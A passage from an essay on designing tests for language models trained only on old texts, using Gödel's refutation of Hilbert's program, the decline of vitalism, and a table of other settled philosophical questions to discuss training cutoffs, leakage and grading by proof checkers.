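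The construction of the sentence G starts with a formula that has one blank, for a number y: "No number is the code of a proof of the formula you get by putting y into the blank of the formula with code y." This formula has its own code, d. Putting d into the blank gives G, which is true exactly when there is no proof of the formula you get by putting d into the blank of the formula with code d. That formula is G itself, so G is true exactly when G has no proof. Logicians often gloss G as "I am not provable", but it is a long statement about whole numbers.

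A consistent system cannot prove G. If it did, the proof would have some code n, and the system could confirm by calculation that n is the code of a proof of G. But G amounts to the claim that no number is the code of such a proof, so the system would prove both G and its negation and would be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, no number is the code of a proof of G, which means that G is true.

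If the system proved that G is false, it would prove that some number is the code of a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it is not. This would be odd but not contradictory, because no single proof could go through all the numbers. Gödel ruled it out by assuming ω-consistency, which is stronger than ordinary consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that ordinary consistency is enough if a more complicated sentence replaces G.

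If the system is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The argument that a consistent system does not prove G is elementary, and the system can reproduce it, so the system proves "if this system is consistent, then G." If it also proved "this system is consistent", it would prove G in one more step, which a consistent system can't do.

### What the theorems refute

The second theorem implies the failure of Hilbert's program only with the further premise that every finitary argument can be written out in the system of *Principia*. Given that premise, a finitary proof of the system's consistency could be written out in the system itself, which Gödel had shown to be impossible.

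Gödel did not at first accept the premise that the system could express every finitary argument. Near the end of his paper he wrote that his result did not contradict Hilbert's standpoint, because "there might conceivably be finite proofs which cannot be stated in P", where P is his version of the system. Hilbert's close collaborator Paul Bernays agreed in a January 1931 letter to Gödel that the matter was unsettled. Von Neumann was certain that the system could express any finitary argument.

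Logicians came to accept von Neumann's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that since about 1934 they have almost universally agreed that Peano arithmetic can express every method that counted as finitary before Gödel. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, with addition, multiplication and full induction, and it is much weaker than *Principia*. Philosophers still disagree about where finitary reasoning ends. William Tait identifies it with a system weaker than Peano arithmetic, Charles Parsons considers it weaker still, and Georg Kreisel considers it as strong as Peano arithmetic. The disagreement hardly matters for Hilbert's program, because on all three accounts finitary reasoning is too weak to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

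A few philosophers have tried to save the program in other ways. Michael Detlefsen argued that Gödel's formula is only one way of expressing consistency and that a system may be able to prove others. Mathematically, he was right. For example, one can count a list of formulas as a proof only if no list with a smaller code proves the opposite. A system can prove itself consistent in this sense, but only because the definition excludes the conflicts that a consistency proof was supposed to rule out. Hilbert would probably not have accepted such a proof. More recently, Paulo Guilherme Santos, Wilfried Sieg and Reinhard Kahle, extending work by Sergei Artemov, have argued for a "partial finitism" that allows consistency proofs compatible with Gödel's theorem.

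### What they leave

The theorems rule out one defense against Brouwer, but they don't decide whether he was right about the infinite. They also give no reason to think mathematics is inconsistent. Nor do they show that there are truths nobody could ever prove, since a statement that one system can't prove is provable in another, if only by taking it as an axiom.

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's theorem required him to use something that Peano arithmetic couldn't prove, and he used induction over an ordering longer than the whole numbers. Ordinary induction works because counting down from a whole number always ends. Gentzen's ordering begins 0, 1, 2 and so on, continues after all of these with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and goes on through ω², ω^ω and ever taller towers of ω. Logicians call the first position above all these towers ε₀. Gentzen showed how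 to turn any proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic into another one with a lower position in the ordering. This step could be repeated forever, so if every descent in the ordering also ends, there can't be such a proof.

Gentzen called this principle "indisputable". He had some reason to, because one can write each position below ε₀ as a finite expression and compare any two by simple rules. Peano arithmetic can even prove the principle up to any particular position below ε₀, though not for the whole ordering. But anyone who doubted arithmetic because it deals with an infinite series of numbers is unlikely to be reassured by a proof that relies on a much longer series. Zach remarks that consistency proofs after Hilbert let the infinite back in "through a back door".

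Logicians then asked how much of Hilbert's plan they could carry out for parts of mathematics. One system of analysis, WKL₀, can prove the Hahn–Banach theorem, a central result about infinite-dimensional spaces. Yet whenever WKL₀ proves that for every number x there is a number y such that x and y meet a condition one can check by calculation, a system that many logicians regard as finitary proves the same statement. Proofs of such statements can therefore do without the infinite sets in WKL₀, as Hilbert had hoped. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, reports that logicians can develop most of classical analysis in theories that prove nothing about whole numbers beyond what arithmetic already proves.

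The best short answer to Hilbert's question is therefore no for all of mathematics, and even for all of arithmetic, but yes for a surprisingly large part of mathematics. This is much closer to settled than any answer to Molyneux's problem. Some able people resisted Gödel's theorems at first. The set theorist Ernst Zermelo criticized Gödel harshly, and Church suggested in 1932 that the theorems would not apply to his own system, which turned out to be inconsistent. Serious opposition among working logicians ended after Hilbert and Bernays published the first detailed proof of the second theorem in 1939.

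### Is the end of 1930 early enough?

A cutoff of 31 December 1930 looks safe if one remembers only that Gödel's paper appeared in 1931. The dates are closer than that.

| Date | Event | Could it be in text up to 31 December 1930? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 1930 | Gödel tells the philosopher Rudolf Carnap about his results in Vienna | No, a private conversation |
| 7 September 1930 | Gödel announces the first theorem in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg | Only if someone printed a report within weeks |
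| October 1930 | A Vienna academy journal publishes Gödel's abstract, which includes the second theorem | Yes, in German |
| 17 November 1930 | The journal receives the full paper | No, unpublished |
| 20 November 1930 | Von Neumann writes to Gödel that he has found the second theorem for himself | No, a private letter |
| January 1931 | The full paper appears | No |

Training data that includes everything printed by the end of 1930 could therefore contain the answer. A German or multilingual model needs an earlier cutoff, and the end of 1929 would be a simple choice.

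The training text of the English-language model that Levine and colleagues built is less likely to include Gödel's result, because his abstract was in German and no English translation of the full paper was generally available until 1962. A stray English report could still have mentioned the result, so a tester should search the training text for Gödel's name. Dating errors are a bigger worry, because one later logic book filed under the wrong year could contain the whole argument.

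But the language barrier also excludes most of what the model would need to understand the question. Hilbert and Bernays set out the finitary standpoint in German papers and lectures, and the standard English translations of most of these date from 1967 or later. A model limited to English text could have been trained on *Principia* but might have learned little about Hilbert's aims. If it answered badly, the tester could not tell whether the cause was poor reasoning or the absence of the program from its training data. The tester can reduce this problem by adding a page of background to the prompt, written only from sources published before the cutoff.

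### What to ask

The most faithful wording keeps Hilbert's own aim: "Take a system of axioms and rules, such as that of *Principia Mathematica*, in which one can carry out ordinary mathematics. Can one show, by elementary reasoning about finite arrangements of signs, that it never leads to a contradiction? Give your reasons." The answer key is "no", but it depends on the extra premise about what finitary reasoning includes. A narrower wording avoids that premise by asking the successor question, which Gödel's theorem answers exactly: "Suppose the system of *Principia Mathematica* is free of contradiction. Does the system contain a proof of that fact?" But this wording hints that a system might contain statements about itself, which was a large part of Gödel's discovery, so the tester should ask the broader question first and the narrower one in a separate conversation.

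A model could easily guess the correct answer, "no", and someone in 1930 could have reached it on respectable grounds without having Gödel's idea. Brouwer had suggested in a 1928 Vienna lecture that mathematics is inexhaustible and that nobody can completely formalize it. Bernays and the logician Alfred Tarski had also discussed that year whether set theory might be incomplete. A model that repeated Brouwer's view would be right, but it would not have explained why a consistency proof in particular must fail.

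Finding the argument would be far more impressive, and Gödel's route to it suggests what a tester might reasonably hope for. Zach explains in *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme I'* that Gödel began by trying to help Hilbert. He wanted to use arithmetic to prove the consistency of analysis, and for this he needed to define truth for arithmetical sentences within arithmetic. He found that this was impossible, because such a definition would produce a version of the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". But he could define *provability* within arithmetic. So truth and provability must be different, and if everything provable is true, some truths are not provable.

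This shorter argument doesn't identify a particular unprovable sentence or yet show that the system can't prove its own consistency. It would still be remarkable for a model to produce it from texts available in 1929. By then the liar paradox was ancient, and Hilbert's idea of treating proofs as mathematical objects was well known. If the answer key included only Gödel's published proof, the model would get no credit for this argument.

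Von Neumann provides a rare human comparison. He heard Gödel announce the first theorem on 7 September 1930 and had worked out the second by 20 November. A tester could give a historical model the first theorem, in language its period would have understood, and ask what follows for Hilbert's program. This is much easier than finding both theorems, so a model that failed the original question might still pass. Failure would be only weak evidence against a model, because von Neumann was an exceptional mathematician who had already worked on the program.

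### Letting a computer grade the argument

If the model does offer an argument, someone has to decide whether it works. A grader who knows Gödel's proof, whether a human or another language model, may read the proof into a vague paragraph about self-reference.

A proof checker is a program that goes through a proof written in a formal system and accepts each line only if it is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Such a program is possible because logicians define a formal system so that a machine can always determine whether a list of formulas is a proof. Gödel opened his paper by observing that mathematicians had formalized large parts of their subject, so that a few mechanical rules were enough to carry out proofs. The checker's verdict does not depend on who wrote a proof or how confident they sounded. The checker can also be short enough for people to inspect,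 unlike a language model's parameters.

The core of the second theorem makes a good example. Write Prov(A) for the formula that expresses "the system proves A", so that the system's consistency is the formula not-Prov(0 = 1). The tester supplies G and three facts about provability: whatever the system proves, it proves that it proves; it can follow its own basic rule of inference; and it can prove the first of these facts about itself. The argument then takes six lines:

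1. G if and only if not-Prov(G).
2. If Prov(G), then Prov(not-Prov(G)). (From line 1.)
3. If Prov(G), then Prov(Prov(G)).
4. If Prov(G), then Prov(0 = 1). (From lines 2 and 3, since the system would prove a contradiction.)
5. If not-Prov(0 = 1), then not-Prov(G). (From line 4.)
6. If not-Prov(0 = 1), then G. (From lines 1 and 5.)

Line 6 is the statement that if the system is consistent, then G. A checker would need a few more small steps between these lines, but it could verify all of them instantly. If the model left out line 3, the checker would reject line 4, however persuasive the surrounding prose was.

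The tester has to write the statement that the model must prove, including the definition of Prov. Otherwise a model could choose a convenient definition, as in the attempts to get around Gödel by redefining proof, and the checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The supplied facts also reveal much of the proof. Martin Löb published them in their modern form in 1955, so a model that completes the six lines has done something closer to von Neumann's task than to Gödel's.

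A historical model was not trained on the input language of a modern proof checker, so it will probably express any idea it has in ordinary prose with some of *Principia*'s notation. The tester could ask a modern model to translate, but that model was trained on text about Gödel's work and could repair a bad argument while translating it. To check for this, the tester could give the translator several other arguments, including some deliberately empty ones. If it turns an empty argument into an accepted proof, the tester can't learn anything about the historical model from an accepted proof. The tester could also require the translator to mark every step it adds, so that a person can see how much of the proof came from the original.

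A proof checker's rejection is weaker evidence than its acceptance. Gödel only sketched his proof of the second theorem and promised the details in a sequel he never wrote, so a checker would have rejected what he published. So it makes sense to use the checker only to award the highest scores and to have people judge partial ideas, such as coding proofs as numbers or separating truth from provability.

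Even with an accepted proof, the tester has to control what the model read, because a model that had memorized Gödel's argument from a misdated book would pass as easily as one that had discovered it. People also have to judge whether the formal system captures everything Hilbert meant by "finitary", since no proof checker can confirm that. Gödel and Bernays hesitated over this point in January 1931, when they already had the proof. A model that found the proof and then raised the same doubt would deserve extra credit, but under a simple answer key the doubt would count as a mistake.

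## Vitalism: a question settled gradually

Vitalists believed that living things depend on something that physics and chemistry cannot explain. Nearly all biologists have given up this view, but no theorem or experiment marks when they did. A tester who asks a historical model whether vitalism is true therefore has no obvious cutoff date to use. Testers can do better by breaking the question into narrower ones with datable answers, such as whether sugar can ferment without living yeast.

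### Three forms of vitalism

Some vitalists believed in a special substance or force in living matter. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius described such a force in his textbook of 1837, as Ramberg recounts in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry* (2000). Berzelius thought the elements obeyed different laws in living bodies, and that the life force, unlike gravity, was not a property of the elements themselves.

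The German embryologist Hans Driesch thought that chemical reactions built the embryo, but that something other than a chemical reaction coordinated them so that they produced a complete animal. He denied in 1899 that he was adding a new form of energy to physics. He eventually called the coordinating factor "entelechy", a term from Aristotle.

A weaker claim is that biology has principles of its own, although organisms contain only ordinary matter. Boucher (2026), in *What was really wrong (and right) with vitalism?*, calls this organicism and reserves "vitalism" for theories with an immaterial ingredient. *Reasoning in Life* cites a 1927 French philosophical dictionary that defines vitalism more broadly, as any doctrine of a radical difference between life and other natural phenomena. Organicism has lately revived among biologists and philosophers, and some of its supporters might still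 count as vitalists under the French definition. A tester therefore has to specify which claim the model should judge, and the one biologists have rejected is that life has an immaterial ingredient.

### Driesch's sea urchins

The best evidence for vitalism came from an experiment whose result surprised Driesch. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux had killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle, and the surviving cell had grown into half an embryo. Roux concluded that each cell's fate was already fixed, like a tile's place in a mosaic.

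Driesch set out in 1891 to confirm this with sea urchins, whose first two cells he could separate by shaking. According to Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, he put about a hundred two-celled embryos in a small glass tube of sea water and shook it hard for five minutes, which separated only about ten cells. After several rounds he had about fifty, of which thirty survived the first few divisions. They divided at first as if each were half of an embryo, and Driesch went to bed expecting half-formed larvae. The next day he found small but complete ones.

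He also squeezed embryos between glass plates, which pushed the cell nuclei into the wrong regions. These embryos grew into normal larvae too, according to Oxford University Press' *Squeezing the Conditions of Specification*. The result counted against a popular theory that each division of the nucleus distributed different hereditary material to different parts of the body.

Churchill, in *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy*, shows that Driesch had a detailed chemical theory of development in 1894, before he turned to vitalism. In this theory, every nucleus contained the same mixture of active substances, and the surrounding cell material determined which stimuli reached the nucleus. Each reaction triggered others, and the embryo became more complex as they spread.

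That winter in Naples, Driesch got a result that was hard to explain with his theory. He cut older embryos in half after a simple gut had started to form, and both halves healed and grew into small larvae. The gut normally has three sections, and they had their usual proportions in the small larvae. Chemical signals might mark the right places in an undamaged gut, but Driesch could not see how they would move to the right places in a gut of any size. He reasoned that a machine might have a spare program for one kind of damage but not for every possible cut, because there were infinitely many. He concluded that no machine could do what the embryo did.

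This was a serious argument from good data, and mechanists at the time had no detailed answer to it. Its weak step was Driesch's inference that no machine could explain the data because he could not think of one that did. Churchill suspects that Driesch reasoned this way because he thought of the nucleus as a uniform chemical mixture, which left him few mechanisms to try. Later embryologists found that cells send one another chemical signals and respond to them according to where they are. If the pattern of signals shrinks with the embryo, the same rule can produce the right proportions at many sizes, without a separate plan for each cut.

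### Wöhler's urea and the legend

Popular accounts often date the end of vitalism to 1828, when the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a compound found in urine. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Vital Force* still says that a single experiment destroyed the theory that year. Ramberg argues that this story is largely a legend chemists created afterward.

Wöhler had been trying to make a salt, ammonium cyanate, from cyanic acid and ammonia. He got urea instead, which contains the same atoms in a different arrangement:

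NH₄OCN → CO(NH₂)₂

Chemists were excited mainly because two such different substances could have the same composition. Wöhler boasted to Berzelius that he could make urea without a kidney. But he also wondered whether this counted as making an organic substance from inorganic ones, since chemists normally obtained his ingredients from organic material.

Berzelius congratulated Wöhler but did not mention vitalism. Nine years later he wrote 26 pages on how organic and inorganic matter differ, without mentioning urea. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was a true organic compound. Ramberg finds the earliest published version of the legend in a history of chemistry from the 1840s, and a popular history of 1931 portrayed Wöhler as a crusader against the life force. Ramberg examined 33 American textbooks from 1922 to 1996, and 30 of them mention the synthesis.

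Wöhler had shown that a chemist could make one animal product outside an animal. Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid in 1845 from materials that were more clearly inorganic than Wöhler's, and Marcellin Berthelot made many other compounds. Together these results refuted the claim that only living things can produce organic substances. They did not refute the view that a life force organizes those substances into a body, so a vitalist could accept artificial urea and still deny that any chemist would ever make a kidney.

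The legend could also mislead a tester who writes a scoring key from textbooks. The tester might expect a model with an 1840 cutoff to reject vitalism because Wöhler had synthesized urea, and mark it down for agreeing with Berzelius, who knew as much about that result as anyone.

### Fermentation without cells

The vitalists were right on an important point about fermentation, that it does not occur in nature without live yeast. In the 1830s, three researchers reported that yeast consists of living cells that turn sugar into alcohol. Berzelius dismissed the idea, and Wöhler and Justus Liebig mocked it in a satire in which tiny yeast animals swallowed sugar and excreted alcohol. Louis Pasteur's experiments later convinced most scientists that the vitalists were right on this point.

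Moritz Traube suggested in 1858 that a chemical substance in yeast cells causes fermentation. Chemists already knew of similar substances, now called enzymes, such as pepsin, which digests protein in the stomach. But nobody managed to extract one from yeast that could ferment sugar to alcohol. According to the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1907 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, scientists came to regard this fermentation as an "expression of life" that apparently couldn't be studied more closely.

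Eduard Buchner won that prize. In his 1897 paper *Alcoholic fermentation without yeast cells*, he described grinding a kilogram of brewers' yeast with an equal weight of quartz sand and some powdery rock until the mass turned moist. He added a little water, wrapped the paste in cloth and squeezed it in a hydraulic press, which gave him half a liter of clear yellow juice. When he added sugar, the mixture began to bubble within an hour and went on for days.

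The juice still fermented sugar after Buchner passed it through a filter that held back all yeast cells, so living yeast cells were not the cause. Scraps of living cell material could still have caused the fermentation. Buchner's *Cell-free fermentation* (1907) argues against this on the grounds that toluene stops live yeast from fermenting sugar but does not stop the juice. The juice also fermented sugar after he dried it to a solid and dissolved it again.

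Buchner said that the chemists and their opponents had both been partly right, because living cells produce the enzyme but the enzyme itself is lifeless. He also admitted that nobody had yet prepared a pure sample of any enzyme.

### From eggs to genes

In 1899 the physiologist Jacques Loeb got unfertilized sea urchin eggs to develop by treating them with magnesium chloride. A simple salt could evidently do part of a sperm's job, so development could start without a vital spark from the father. Driesch described the work in a 1907 Gifford Lecture, *The Individual Organism with Regard to Form and Metabolism*, and called such processes "hardly of any philosophic interest". He had a point on his own terms, since the egg was already alive and he wanted to know what guided its development, not what started it.

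Biochemists gradually worked out how enzymes act. James Sumner crystallized one in 1926, and Euler-Chelpin reported in his Nobel lecture that researchers had identified the group of atoms that binds another enzyme to its target. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added artificial RNA to an extract of broken bacteria, and the extract assembled a simple protein chain. This showed that the machinery for reading genes can work outside living cells, much as Buchner had shown for fermentation.

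The discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 bears more directly on Driesch's puzzle. Each of DNA's two strands can serve as a template for the other, so a cell can copy all its hereditary information before it divides. This explains how each half of a divided embryo can have complete instructions, which is hard to imagine if one thinks of the embryo as a single machine. Explaining how a half-sized gut develops the right proportions took further work on the signals between cells.

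### Refuted or abandoned?

Experiments refuted several vitalist claims, including that fermentation requires living cells, but could not refute the general vitalist view in the same way. *So what do we really mean when we say that systems biology is holistic?* describes vitalists as holding that no amount of physical detail could explain why something is alive. Someone who believes that can accept each newly discovered mechanism and still say that the essential thing is missing.

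Biologists gave up vitalism largely because it explained nothing. *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe* recalls the British biologist Julian Huxley's joke that a vital force explains life about as well as an "élan locomotif" explains a railway engine. Boucher considers the view that vitalism lost to better theories, as phlogiston did, but objects that nobody can say what evidence for an immaterial force would look like. Boucher leans toward the view that "immaterial" has no clear meaning, but also explores a more charitable reading, in which vitalists were pointing to something not yet known, much as some philosophers do about consciousness.

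It is probably fairest to say that vitalism was abandoned after it lost its testable parts, which also explains why its end is so hard to date. Boucher quotes a judgment that most scientists were vitalists until about the mid-nineteenth century, but *Organic form and evolution* describes vitalism as the strongest approach to the study of form in early twentieth-century Italy.

### Turning vitalism into dated predictions

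Each of the narrower questions has a cutoff after which it stops being a fair test.

| Question | Answer | Main evidence | Latest reasonable cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is yeast a lifeless by-product of fermentation? | No | Microscope work and experiments in the 1830s, then Pasteur | 1830 |
| Can a chemist make an organic compound from inorganic ones? | Yes | Urea in 1828, acetic acid in 1845 | 1823, because Wöhler published an early hint in 1824 |
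| If someone separates a sea urchin embryo's first two cells, will each form half a larva? | No | Driesch, 1891 | 1890 |
| Can sugar ferment to alcohol without living cells? | Yes | Buchner, 1897 | 1896, but 1890 is a harder test |
| Can a chemical treatment make an unfertilized sea urchin egg develop? | Yes | Loeb, 1899 | 1895 |

The wording matters because it is easy to phrase every question so that "yes" is correct, which would give full marks to a model that always agrees. Including questions that the opponents of vitalism got wrong also helps, because otherwise a model could do well by always choosing the chemical explanation.

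To pose the fermentation question with a cutoff at the end of 1890, a tester could ask: "Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbonic acid. Suppose someone breaks open the yeast cells and removes everything living from the liquid inside. Will that liquid still do this to fresh sugar? Give a probability and your reasons."

The model would have good reasons to take either side. Chemists had already extracted several enzymes from plants and animals, including one from yeast that splits cane sugar into simpler sugars. Many eminent scientists supported Traube. In 1890, the French bacteriologist Pierre Miquel showed that an enzyme breaks down urea, a process that had also seemed to need live bacteria. But the botanist Carl von Nägeli had pointed out that the known enzymes caused only simple reactions that chemists could easily imitate, whereas nobody could imitate the breakdown of sugar into alcohol.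 Everyone who had looked in yeast for an enzyme that causes this breakdown had also failed to find it.

Deciding how much those failures should count is a good test of reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts out 80% confident that the enzyme exists. Buchner's lecture lists six researchers or teams who had looked for it without success by 1890. If each had a 50% chance of missing a real enzyme, independently of the others, the six failures would divide the odds that it exists by 64 and leave the model about 6% confident. But the attempts were not independent. Researchers had soaked yeast in water for weeks, boiled it with glycerin or spent an hour crushing a single gram, and a delicate substance might not survive any of these treatments. If the failures share one cause, they count as little more than one failure, which would divide the odds by two and leave the model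 about 67% confident.

A strong answer would notice this and suggest a faster, gentler method. The clues were already in print. Nägeli and a colleague wrote in 1878 that yeast cells were too small to break open mechanically, but Marie von Manasséin had shown in 1872 that grinding yeast with sand worked well. A model that connected these clues would come close to proposing Buchner's experiment seven years before he published it. The tester should give such an answer more credit than a bare "yes", and should not mention sand or speed in the question.

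According to the encyclopedia article *Eduard Buchner*, Manasséin also claimed to have produced fermentation without living cells. In his lecture, Buchner credits her only with the grinding. A model that cites her claim may be recalling a disputed report rather than predicting, so the tester should search the training text for her name.

Moving the cutoff greatly changes the question's difficulty. An 1850 cutoff would exclude Traube's theory and most of Pasteur's work, and the one direct test that the training text might include had failed. In 1846 the Berlin researcher Lüdersdorff crushed yeast under a glass roller, added sugar and saw no gas. A confident "yes" from a model with that cutoff would look more like luck than insight. An 1896 cutoff makes the question much easier, because by then Emil Fischer and Paul Lindner had ground up another fungus and found an enzyme that soaking had failed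 to extract. Testing models with all three cutoffs would reveal more than a single right answer, because it would show whether their confidence rises as the evidence improves.

### What the small questions leave out

A model could answer every question in the table correctly and still favor vitalism. Driesch was a vitalist in 1907, when all five answers were known and he had supplied one of them himself. On the sea urchin question, a model gets credit for predicting the result that did most to persuade him of vitalism.

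The five answers also overlap as evidence of how well a model reasons. Someone who expects chemistry to explain whatever happens in living things will probably answer the questions about urea, fermentation and unfertilized eggs correctly, so a tester who counts three successes is partly counting one opinion three times.

Asking a model with an 1890 cutoff whether vitalism is true would not help much, because a model that rejected it might only be repeating what most physiologists thought. By then mechanism was the respectable view among experimenters. In the mid-1890s, Roux and the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond both criticized Driesch for sounding like a vitalist, when he still insisted that he was not one.

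A better way to keep the philosophical part is to give Driesch's argument to a model with a 1910 cutoff and ask whether the argument works. His lectures were available in English by then, and the model could not know about DNA. It might know from the textbook *Experimental Embryology* (1909) that eggs contain definite substances needed to form the first organs, which weakens the picture of a uniform mixture. A good answer would say that many parts with the same instructions, each responding to its neighbors, might restore a pattern after any cut. A person would have to grade the answer and accept a sound objection even if it looked nothing like the mechanism biologists later found.

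## Which questions qualify, and how few there are

Of the three cases so far, only Hilbert's question can go into a test more or less as he asked it. Molyneux's problem and vitalism both had to be replaced with narrower questions. If famous cases need this much revision, a long list of good ones is unlikely. With only a dozen questions, a tester can hardly tell a good way of reasoning from a lucky one.

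### What a question needs

Experts must have disagreed about the question before the cutoff. If they all gave the answer that later proved right, a model can score by repeating them, and if they were all wrong, a model that fails has done no worse than they did. Fermentation in 1890 is close to ideal, because eminent scientists on both sides had evidence.

Evidence or proof must then have ended the disagreement, since philosophers sometimes converge for other reasons. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers discusses the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. The distinction fell out of favor in the decades after W. V. Quine attacked it, which Chalmers links partly to Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students. Yet in a 2009 survey of professional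 philosophers, 65% accepted or leaned toward the distinction. A tester who wrote an answer key at the height of Quine's influence might well have marked as wrong the view that most of those surveyed later favored.

The same condition excludes many questions close to ethics. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman mentions the divine right of kings as a doctrine that philosophical reasoning could help assess. Hardly anyone defends it now, but no experiment or theorem refuted it. Chalmers notes that where philosophers have come to agree on matters such as human equality, the rest of society has moved the same way. Predicting this change would test a model's ability to forecast opinion, which is a different skill from working out who is right.

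We must also be able to date the settlement, or at least its start, and we can't do that for vitalism. A slow settlement is less of a problem, because the tester can set the cutoff before the first strong evidence appeared.

Finally, the old texts must contain something to reason from. A theorem meets this condition in principle, because it follows from axioms that people already had or could have written down, but an experimental question may not. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. By then Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight, and chemists knew that different salts give a flame different colors, so a model with an 1835 cutoff could at least have raised the possibility of a connection. Around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen made that connection. Each element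 absorbs its own set of colors, so the dark lines reveal which elements the Sun's atmosphere contains.

Comte's claim has a less obvious flaw as a test item, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls logical leakage. The paper gives the example of testing a forecaster in 2025 on an old question, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only "no" could have been confirmed by 2025, and a forecaster that knew the test date could deduce the answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had answers that could be deduced this way.

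Comte claimed that nobody could ever find out what stars are made of. If he had been right, nobody could have confirmed it by now, so the existence of an answer key shows that he was wrong. A historical model may not infer that the question comes from its future, but a tester should not rely on that. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. "Are the stars made of the same elements as the Earth?" passes, because astronomers could have found either answer.

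### When a question stops being philosophy

Settled philosophical questions are hard to find partly because people stop calling them philosophical. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1912 that once definite knowledge of a subject becomes possible, "this subject ceases to be called philosophy" and becomes a separate science (reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *What Is Philosophy?*). His example is the study of the heavens. If he was right, a tester who looks only in philosophy books will miss most of the candidates, which are now in astronomy, chemistry and logic textbooks.

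Chalmers calls this process "disciplinary speciation" and thinks it explains only part of philosophy's slow progress. The new sciences have often left unanswered the philosophical question they grew out of. Psychology has done little to settle how the mind relates to the body, and linguistics has not settled the deepest questions about meaning. Scientists often answer a successor question that is narrow enough for their methods.

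His account of why philosophers rarely convince one another also explains the gap. An argument persuades nearly everyone only if nearly everyone accepts its premises. Experiments and theorems supply such premises, but drawing a philosophical conclusion from them usually takes a further "bridging" premise, which opponents can usually deny without much embarrassment.

A tester can check each candidate question by writing down its bridging premise and finding out whether experts accept it. Hilbert's original question can go into the test because nearly all logicians accept its premise, that a system like *Principia* can express all finitary reasoning. Molyneux's question depends on the premise that the patients saw the shapes properly. Critics deny this, so only the successor question can go in.

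The philosopher Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, arguing that philosophers overlook solved problems because they confuse a problem with its topic. Descartes assumed that matter is nothing but extension in space when he argued that the mind is not physical. Scientists and philosophers later abandoned that assumption, so Stoljar counts Descartes's problem as solved and today's debate about consciousness as a new problem on the same topic. Similarly, he thinks David Hume assumed, in arguing against induction, that a conclusion is reasonable only if the premises logically guarantee it, which few philosophers now believe.

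Stoljar calls the newer problem the successor, so for him the original is solved and the successor is open. The reverse is true of Molyneux's problem. Stoljar's examples show that whether a question counts as settled depends largely on which wording a tester takes to be the original, but they don't make good test items. Philosophers rejected Hume's assumption by argument rather than by experiment or proof, and the idea that matter is mere extension faded without a clear date.

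### Twelve candidates

The table includes the three cases already discussed and nine others. In every row, "no" is the answer that a doubter would give.

| Question | Posed | Settled | Kind of settlement | Answer | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can newly sighted people recognize at first sight shapes they know by touch? | 1688 | 2011, for block shapes | Experiment | No | Whether they could with simpler shapes, a hint or more time |
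| Can finitary reasoning prove arithmetic consistent? | 1920s | 1931 | Proof | No | How much of mathematics a weaker program can justify |
| Does life have an immaterial ingredient? | Antiquity | No single date | Many experiments, then abandonment | No | Whether biology has principles of its own |
| Must physical space obey Euclid's geometry? | 1781, Kant | 1915–1919 | Theory, then observation | No | Whether geometry is partly a convention |
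| Do atoms exist? | Antiquity; 1808 in chemistry | About 1908–1913 | Experiment | Yes | Whether success justifies belief in unobservable things generally |
| Can people find out what stars are made of? | 1835, Comte | About 1860 | Observation | Yes | Whether other facts are permanently out of reach |
| Can a mechanical procedure decide whether any formula of basic logic is valid? | 1928, Hilbert and Ackermann | 1936 | Proof | No | Whether the formal definition covers every possible procedure |
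| Can the usual axioms of set theory settle the continuum hypothesis? | 1878, for the hypothesis itself | 1938 and 1963 | Proof | No | Whether the hypothesis is true |
| Can preset properties and purely local influences explain quantum correlations? | 1935 | 1964; experiments 1972–2015 | Proof and experiment | No | Which assumption to give up |
| Can a voting rule always turn rankings into a fair group ranking? | 1785, in an early form | 1951 | Proof | No | Which fairness condition to relax |
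| Is the probability of "if A, then C" always the probability of C given A? | About 1970 | 1976 | Proof | No | What "if" sentences mean |
| Can a theory of infinitely small numbers be consistent? | 1734, Berkeley | 1961 | Proof | Yes | Whether such numbers exist |

The row on "if" sentences is the neatest. Robert Stalnaker proposed that the probability of "if A, then C" is the probability of C given A. This sounds right. For a fair die, "if it lands even, it lands six" seems to have a probability of 1/3. In 1976 David Lewis showed that the rule can't hold in general. If it does, it must still hold after someone learns whether C is true. Someone who learns that C is true should then give the "if" sentence a probability of 1, and someone who learns that C is false should give it 0. Averaging the two cases gives

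P(if A, then C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C).

So A would make no difference, and the probability for the die would be 1/6, not 1/3. Chalmers lists Lewis's result among the few arguments that almost all philosophers accept. The proof uses only old rules of probability, so a model with a training cutoff just before it was published would have everything needed to derive it. But the dispute was short and involved few people.

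The row on quantum mechanics is closer to what a tester wants, because it concerns what the world is like. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Measuring one of two separated particles can let a physicist predict a result for the other, and the natural explanation is that both particles carried their results from the start. John Bell found in 1964 that this explanation has testable consequences.

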